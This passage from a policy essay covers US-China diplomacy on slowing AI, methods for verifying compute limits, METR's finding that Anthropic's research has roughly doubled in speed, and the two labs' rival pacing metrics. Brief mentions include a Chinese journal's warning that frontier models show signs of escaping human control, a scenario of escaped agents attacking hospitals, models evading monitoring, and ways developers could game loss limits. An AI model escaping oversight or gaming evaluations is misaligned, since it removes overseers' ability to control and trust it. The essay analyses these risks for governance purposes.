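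Two ministries also criticised the essay. The commerce ministry, which administers China's own export controls, called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) quotes these remarks, which the Global Times carried, in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, and points out that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Foreign ministry spokespeople state the government's position, though usually in very general terms.

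The Chinese critics have a point about chips. In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. These positions need not conflict, since the United States negotiated with the Soviet Union while building more weapons, and chip controls could be traded away. But Amodei's September outline offers no such trade, and he wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the controls would stay whatever China agreed to.

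The claim that he wants to exclude China from global governance is weaker, because the third step of his plan is to seek agreements with China. The editorial also warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control", so even the Global Times treated that danger as real.

Chinese academics, none of whom speaks for the government, questioned Anthropic's motives much as American critics did. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from a Fudan University centre, noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share offering days before its June essay. It also said that the essay called on the world's major labs to slow down or pause, but Anthropic had asked only for the option to do so.

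China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The agency strongly influences industrial policy but does not pass laws, and safety standards would not necessarily limit how fast developers train models.

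The same month, Qiushi, the theory journal of the party's Central Committee, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is not a government decision, but the journal is unlikely to have printed it if the leadership regarded such warnings as an American trick.

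On 8 December a journalist asked Mao Ning about Amodei's latest remarks on a global pause. She called for a governance framework "based on broad consensus" and for prompt measures to stop AI from getting out of control, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). She neither accepted nor rejected a pause. No Chinese official offered to slow down, proposed a limit or agreed to inspections in any of these statements.

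### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

After the May summit, China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China gave no date, and the United States at first issued no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower plan, a protocol to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Both governments have good reason to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, but neither would have to slow AI development to do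 so.

The two sides discussed AI again during trade talks shortly before the September summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". At the summit, the two sides committed in writing to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

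*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical. However, the White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the quoted Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is trivial in itself, but it is a reason to check the Chinese version before relying on an American account of the agreement.

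In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) writes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. The channel could still be valuable, because if thousands of escaped agents attacked Chinese hospitals from American servers, Beijing would need to learn quickly that Washington had not ordered the attack. But the channel does not slow AI development. CBS News reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

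By 11 November Bessent was saying that the two countries had launched the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Eight days later in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without going into what it means, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The most specific result, which Bessent described afterwards, is that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

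The United States tightened restrictions on AI chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips remained unresolved. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) warned that the new restrictions would strain relations.

After three summits, the governments had announced no limit on training, no count of chips and no inspections. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Americans who say China would never agree to a slowdown therefore cannot cite a Chinese refusal of an American offer.

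But Xi gave up little by making his call. The country that is behind gains when the leading country slows down. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that analysts thought Xi had gained more than Trump from the year's summits. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much better evidence that China wants a slowdown.

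Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first limits on strategic nuclear weapons nine years later, in 1972. If Amodei is even roughly right about how soon AI could cause serious damage, Washington and Beijing have less than nine years to get from an incident channel to limits on AI.

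### How each country could check the other

A slowdown agreement would need limits that each country could check on the other's territory without learning how to copy the other's models. Such an agreement might, for example, forbid the hypothetical training run used earlier to compare plans, which uses about 32,000 chips for 90 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | How ready it is |
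|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and sales records | How much computing a country could do | Smuggled chips, unrecorded domestic chips, and what any chip is used for | Sellers already keep records, but the two governments would have to agree to share them |
| Inspection of data centres | Extra chips and forbidden wiring at known sites | Secret sites, and software that inspectors may not examine | Possible soon if both governments consent |
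| Power and network monitoring | Large secret sites, and the heavy traffic between chips during pretraining | Small sites, and training that resembles ordinary use | Basic tools exist, but sensors that both countries trust need more work |
| Checks on what chips have computed | False statements about a declared training run | Anything done on undeclared chips | Mostly research and early prototypes |

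Chip counts are a natural starting point because only a few companies make advanced AI chips, but the count has to be almost complete. Suppose China has a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 95% of them. The other 50,000 could finish the forbidden training run in about 58 days. Even if inspectors accounted for 99%, the remaining 10,000 could finish it in less than ten months.

American export controls make it harder to count China's AI chips. A company that has smuggled chips has a strong reason to hide them, so an agreement might need to include an amnesty. China could also make more of its own chips. Chinese commentators expect further restrictions to push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Inspectors would then need access to Chinese factories, since American sales records would cover a shrinking share of the chips.

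Inspectors at a data centre could count chips, read serial numbers and trace cables without any new technology. The main obstacle is political, because the American and Chinese governments would both fear that the inspectors were spies or saboteurs. Inspectors would also struggle to tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

Power use can reveal undeclared sites. With cooling and other equipment, 32,000 chips might draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes. That is hard to hide from an intelligence agency that watches power lines and cooling equipment by satellite. But 320 chips, enough to reach the draft treaty's limit in 90 days, would draw less than half a megawatt, and many ordinary factories use more.

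**Network traffic** can help inspectors tell what the chips are doing. In pretraining, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, whereas a finished model can serve customers from a small group of chips. Inspectors could therefore limit the capacity of the cables between groups, which would make large pretraining runs impractically slow. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because the model spends much of its time writing answers for a grader, which looks much like serving customers. The United Nations' optimism about telling training from inference is therefore more justified for pretraining than for reinforcement learning.

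**Checks on past computation** could work as follows:

1. While a model trains, a secure device regularly records a digital fingerprint of its weights.
2. The developer later submits the code, the data and saved copies of the weights.
3. Inspectors pick parts of the run at random and repeat them.
4. If the repeated parts do not produce matching weights, the developer has to explain why.

Inspectors could check the run by repeating a random sample of it. Suppose they divide it into 1,000 parts, and the developer has lied about 50 of them. If they repeat 60 parts chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one lie, using 6% of the original run's computation. But each country would have to trust the recording device and the computers that repeat the work, and the developer would have to expose some of its most valuable secrets to those machines.

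*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) finds that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. But many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against anyone determined to cheat.

These methods suit a pause better than pacing. To enforce a halt to large training runs, inspectors only have to detect whether any are taking place. To enforce a speed limit, they would also have to measure how much each run improved the model. A waiting period would be harder still to enforce, because inspectors would have to know what Chinese and American researchers were asking their models to do. Amodei prefers pacing to pausing, but a pause would probably be easier to enforce between rival states.

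### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

Nuclear arms control shows that bitter rivals can accept intrusive checks. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Governments could similarly station inspectors at chip factories. Frontier models require advanced chips, just as nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, and all of these are scarce inputs that few countries can make.

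However, governments would have to renegotiate a compute limit often as algorithms improved, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes. Two governments can watch each other dismantle warheads, but neither could be sure the other had deleted every copy of a forbidden model. Distant instruments can detect the shock waves from most nuclear test explosions, while a training run produces nothing comparable.

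A country might also gain more by cheating on an AI agreement than on a nuclear treaty. A few hidden missiles would not have given either Cold War superpower a decisive advantage, because each already had thousands. But if recursive self-improvement is as powerful as some people fear, a country with one hidden AI project could overtake all the others. An AI agreement would then need more reliable inspections than nuclear treaties did, but the inspection methods available at the start would be less reliable.

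The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal strategic forces when they agreed to limit them in 1972, but in AI the United States leads China. China might reject a freeze at present levels because it would preserve that lead, and the United States might reject a common ceiling because it would let China catch up.

Biological weapons may be a closer parallel, because the equipment for making them also has many peaceful uses. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, which had no inspection system, and then ran an enormous secret programme. Negotiators spent years on a system of checks, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), Jordan Ryan, a former United Nations official, concludes from this failure that governments should start designing AI inspections early. He is right that waiting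 will not make them easier, but the episode also shows the risk of signing an agreement before working out the checks.

### The countries outside a coalition of democracies

Ryan mainly criticises the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed in June. Ryan objects that dangers such as an engineered disease would also threaten people in countries outside the coalition, and that poor countries with weak health systems and cyber defences could suffer most. Ryan points out that Amodei's essay nevertheless mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of benefits that the coalition might distribute.

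He also argues that a closed group could not inspect places outside its members' territory, as it would need to, and would lack legitimacy with the people it expects to follow its rules. He wants the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on verification, the most exposed countries to help set the standards, and a body with broader membership than any coalition to have authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

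Only a few countries can build frontier models today, so a slowdown could begin without agreement from nearly 200 governments. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers, whereas a UN General Assembly process could take years. An international body that could restrict AI systems would also raise the same worries about political control as a national regulator.

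But Ryan's point about inspection becomes stronger over time. A company that wanted to escape the limits could put its chips in a country that had never accepted those limits, and a government with no say in the rules would have less reason to stop it. At the July conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times. If those countries get their chips and models from China, a coalition of democracies will struggle to track how they use them. It would be wiser to offer such countries a say in the rules before they become important places to train AI.

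Mao Ning's call for "broad consensus" in December resembles Ryan's argument. The call could be a sincere request for wider participation. It could also be a way to delay, since a single government can block a rule that requires everyone's consent.

### Amodei's post of 6 December

On 6 December, Amodei wrote on X that the American industry should not pause on its own, but that if there were "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China", "yes, we should do it". He thought the chances of this were "very low", especially of sustaining a pause for long, "but we should try". He believed a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety and alignment, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

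This sounds more favorable to a pause than his November essay, in which he rejected one. The two statements are easiest to reconcile if in November he meant a pause without China.

The offer is fairly safe for the United States because American companies would stop only once they could check that Chinese ones had stopped. It therefore makes sense even if China will probably refuse. The main danger is a pause that begins and then collapses. Suppose it lasted a year, during which algorithms became three times as efficient and companies doubled their stock of chips. The first training runs afterwards could use six times as much effective compute, and capabilities could jump just as the inspectors left. Amodei is right to worry about how long a pause would last, and an agreement would need rules for ending it gradually.

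Amodei thinks a global slowdown without a joint pause is more realistic. Democracies would adopt controls, including security and export measures that constrain China, and China would limit its own development because AI could threaten the Communist Party. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) lists national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation among the measures he mentioned. Each government would act for its own reasons, so none would have to sign a treaty or admit foreign inspectors.

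There is some evidence for the Chinese half of this scenario. The Qiushi essay and the plans for faster legislation suggest growing concern about loss of control. Since 2023 China has also required many public AI services to pass a security assessment, largely to keep out politically unwelcome content, so the party is willing to delay companies when it feels threatened. But if the party fears the effect of chatbots on public opinion, it might restrict them and still let laboratories build much stronger models for the state, which could speed up AI research without being released to the public.

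Separate controls would also leave American officials unsure how fast China was moving, which they need to know to judge how far American companies can safely slow down. The best Chinese models on public sale would give them only a minimum estimate of China's progress. If they underestimated that progress, the United States could lose its lead without noticing. They might also overestimate it and abandon a slowdown that China was matching.

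Export controls are the part of the scenario that Washington can tighten immediately, and they could slow Chinese companies whatever Beijing thinks about the danger. But they encourage smuggling and domestic chip production, which makes an eventual agreement harder to verify, and they support the Chinese charge that pacing is a way to hold China back. Washington could offer to relax some of them in return for inspections. That would test whether Xi's interest in coordination is serious, but it would also weaken one of the constraints Amodei is counting on.

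## METR's measurement of how fast Anthropic is moving

A government that wants to slow AI development, at home or by agreement with China, needs someone it trusts to measure the pace. The most detailed attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Amodei had made a similar claim in September but relied on the companies' own accounts.

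### What METR examined and found

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also showed them scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

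The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
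|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

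The finding makes Amodei's call for a slowdown look more urgent, but it also shows how fast his own company was moving when he made it. By METR's central estimate, slowing to half speed would only return Anthropic to its pace of 2024 and 2025.

### How such a rate is estimated

Suppose a company's best models score 100, 105, 110 and 115 at six-month intervals, and the next two score 124.5 and 134. The scores rise by 10 points a year at first, then by 19. The recent rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, so the company makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in almost two.

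With so few models, a single result can change the ratio. If the last model had scored 131 instead of 134, a straight line fitted to the last three scores would rise by 16 points a year, and the ratio would fall to 1.6. With the original recent rate of 19 points a year, the ratio would fall to 1.4 if the earlier scores had risen by 13.5 points a year.

METR's baseline covers 19 months, but ABC News compared Anthropic's speed with "last year", and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the baseline as the previous twelve months. The longer period gives a steadier average, but someone who picks the dividing date after seeing the scores is more likely to find a change there. The wide range from METR's alternative analyses is a good reason not to treat 1.9 as precise.

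The ratio also counts points on an index, and equal gains in points do not necessarily mean equal gains in usefulness or danger. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. On 20 November METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If good research judgement remains scarce, it could become the kind of bottleneck that Favaro and Clark described in June.

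### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this is very uncertain. On that estimate, if Anthropic is moving at twice its earlier speed, it would still be moving at about 1.2 times that earlier speed without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

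Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two:

1. Capabilities depend on better algorithms and on more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, quadrupling the researchers' work only doubles the output, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times as much work.
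3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which she considers a surprisingly good match. However, the result depends heavily on the second step. To improve algorithms 2.5 times as fast, researchers would have to do about six times as much work if labour and compute mattered equally, but only about four times as much if labour counted for two thirds. The staff's estimates are also weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February, it criticised the company's use of a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

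According to Cotra, the July version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also uses a factor of two. It sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Anthropic meets when progress is, or is expected to be, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's central estimate makes that plausible, but the range around that estimate includes values well below two.

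### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR says it shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

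Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern for a company that wants the industry to slow down, since publishing a better training method could speed everyone up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason contributed.

Outsiders can examine the reasoning behind the figure of 1.9, but they have to trust METR's judgement on most of the rest. Cotra says that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and this finding may matter more for policy than the current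 speed. The missing evidence might not settle these questions, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

A regulator who measured only released models could notice an acceleration months late. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a jump with Mythos but otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

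The private version of an earlier report gave a clearer picture of Anthropic's pace than the public one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with that number, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

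Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting any report. He supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers or a second evaluator could then check METR's reasoning without giving the details to rival developers.

### How independent METR is

METR relies mainly on donations. In 2024 it announced about $17 million in support through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative hosted by TED. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment but accepted free tokens (usage credits for AI models), which it used mostly to analyse data. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which it says have provided access and tokens.

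METR depends on AI companies more for access than for money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties could not legally audit a client. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

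These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its conduct is some evidence of independent judgement. In May it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

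The finding that speed had doubled is harder to interpret as a sign of independence. It embarrassed Anthropic, which was calling for a slowdown, but it could also have impressed investors two weeks before the company's stock market debut. METR does not seem to have wanted this result, since Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

### How far Anthropic has kept its promise of lasting access

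METR began the assessment a month before Amodei promised to host embedded evaluators. It studied only the speed of research and left after eleven weeks, whereas the promised evaluators would stay indefinitely and check far more. The assessment showed that Anthropic could give outsiders unusually deep access, but it did not fulfil Amodei's promise.

There is little public evidence that Anthropic has gone much further. On its home page, which features the November assessment, METR says it has "previously partnered" with five companies "to pilot frontier risk assessments". It does not mention a permanent team at any of them, though evaluators may have begun work without an announcement on that page. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing how many evaluators it hosts, what they may see and publish, and whether it can send them away.

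The right to publish matters most. Under the November terms, an embedded evaluator could discover that Anthropic had broken a safety commitment but be required to omit the evidence. METR's right to say that something is missing would help, because readers would at least know that the company had hidden something important. Letting a government body see the full findings as well would be safer.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

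Evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

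The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

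Both sides could be partly right. An employee who is supposed to talk to an evaluator can still share something company rules forbid, and a company can enforce such a rule because it dislikes what the evaluator learned. Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI treated the researchers fairly without knowing what they shared and what the rules allowed.

The dismissals could make evaluators' work harder in either case. Employees who are unsure what the rules allow will probably say less, and evaluators depend on interviews to learn which data to ask for. Less than a month earlier, Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access. To make that access useful, OpenAI could publish what staff may tell evaluators and promise not to punish anyone who follows those rules in good faith.

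### What OpenAI and Anthropic published about their own speed

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) on 22 November, and his Anthropic counterpart, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Both released figures for pretraining loss, which AI companies usually keep secret. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and a lower loss means better predictions.

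OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity. If it uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and 0.69 would mean about 50%. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

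*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

These figures do not show that OpenAI accelerated more than Anthropic, because METR's estimate for Anthropic uses an index of finished models' abilities, while OpenAI's figure covers only pretraining. OpenAI also measured loss on text from its own codebase, so a model trained on more code might improve more on this test than in general.

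Even the two companies' loss figures can't be compared directly, because each company measured loss on its own code. Kaplan thinks only the slopes can be compared, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). That comparison is also rough, since some code is easier to predict and leaves less room for improvement. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test for all the companies (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

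Anthropic's data also include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The Chinese outlet also reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A law that required tests only above 10²⁶ operations would therefore not cover most of these models.

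### Why the companies disagree on when to slow down

Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but objects to relying on loss, mainly because it does not capture what models gain from reinforcement learning. His examples include these models:

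| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.9 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warns that developers could change the loss by adjusting the training or the format of the test. He adds that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic also points out that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

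Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. His main concern is recursive self-improvement without human oversight, so he needs to know what finished models contribute to research. Pachocki regards pretraining as the main source of a model's intelligence, which makes loss a natural early warning. They therefore also differ on when to slow down, and AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) describes a disagreement about both the unit of measurement and the threshold. They may disagree less than that suggests, because Pachocki also wants to use other measurements and acknowledges that loss misses advances outside pretraining.

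Larsen and colleagues would support even a simple limit on loss, although they prefer other ways of slowing down. As an example of cheating, they describe an extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give Z a probability of zero, so its measured loss would be infinite whenever a Z came up. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones, they would have to read the training code and examine the data. Developers could also save up better algorithms while the limit was in force and advance quickly once it ended.

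Pachocki does not say who would decide whether a company had crossed a limit. An embedded evaluator with access to the code and data could decide, but those are among the secrets companies least want to publish. Under terms like METR's, the public might learn that a company had passed without seeing most of the evidence.

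## Anthropic's delay and the proposed legal waiting period

On 30 November 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about what to measure, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It outlines five principles for a law to slow AI development and lists steps that Anthropic has taken or plans to take without waiting for one.

Amodei argues that the danger depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, so "with the right choices" the risks can become very small. He rejects stopping development, but adds in a parenthesis that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not say there what evidence would persuade the company.

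### The five principles

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test and audit frontier models.
3. Embedded evaluators would check whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as the company describes.
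4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human involvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen this waiting period substantially.
5. The government would pace the frontier by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

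The power to block would cover a model's training and internal use as well as its release, whereas Amodei's June proposal might have let a company keep using a blocked model internally. He wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Whether that would rule out another order like the one against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depends on details such as deadlines, written reasons and access to a court.

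Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. He supports the power anyway, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work. But he would rather cap the share of compute that companies use for AI research than rely on the fifth principle, which requires someone to judge whether a model's safety has kept up with its abilities. The waiting period largely avoids that problem because an auditor mainly has to check how many days have passed.

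Amodei also answers part of the charge of regulatory capture. Sacks had worried that an approval process would replace liability. Under Amodei's proposal, a company that obeyed the new rules could still be sued, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. However, Amodei wants companies to be liable only when they fail to take reasonable care, which is a more lenient standard than the European Union's strict liability. A company could also cite the tests it had passed as evidence that it had been careful.

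### What Anthropic has done and what it plans

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It says that it is using the time to protect the models' weights against theft and to improve their alignment, and that no security incident prompted the decision. If Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer.

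*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes several other steps. The table lists them separately from the waiting period, which was still a plan.

| Step | Status on 30 November | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining until January | Under way | Evaluators who can see what the company's chips are doing |
| Pause the general release of new frontier models until the filters against misuse improve | Under way | Anyone can see whether new models appear, but not why |
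| Move technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards | Dozens moved in recent months, and more than 100 others were moving | Evaluators who can see staff records |
| Find and fix security issues in internal systems | More than 18,000 fixed | Evaluators or outside security auditors |
| Host embedded evaluators | Begun, according to Amodei | The evaluators themselves |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Planned as an experiment | Evaluators who can see how staff use the model |

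The staff figures are an improvement on Amodei's September promise to redouble safety work, which included no numbers. They also fit his explanation for the slowdown better than the theory that Anthropic was short of money, especially since some of its most senior capabilities leads are among those moving. But Anthropic could hire replacements, so the figures don't show whether its capabilities teams shrank. The 18,000 security issues are even harder to interpret without knowing how serious they were.

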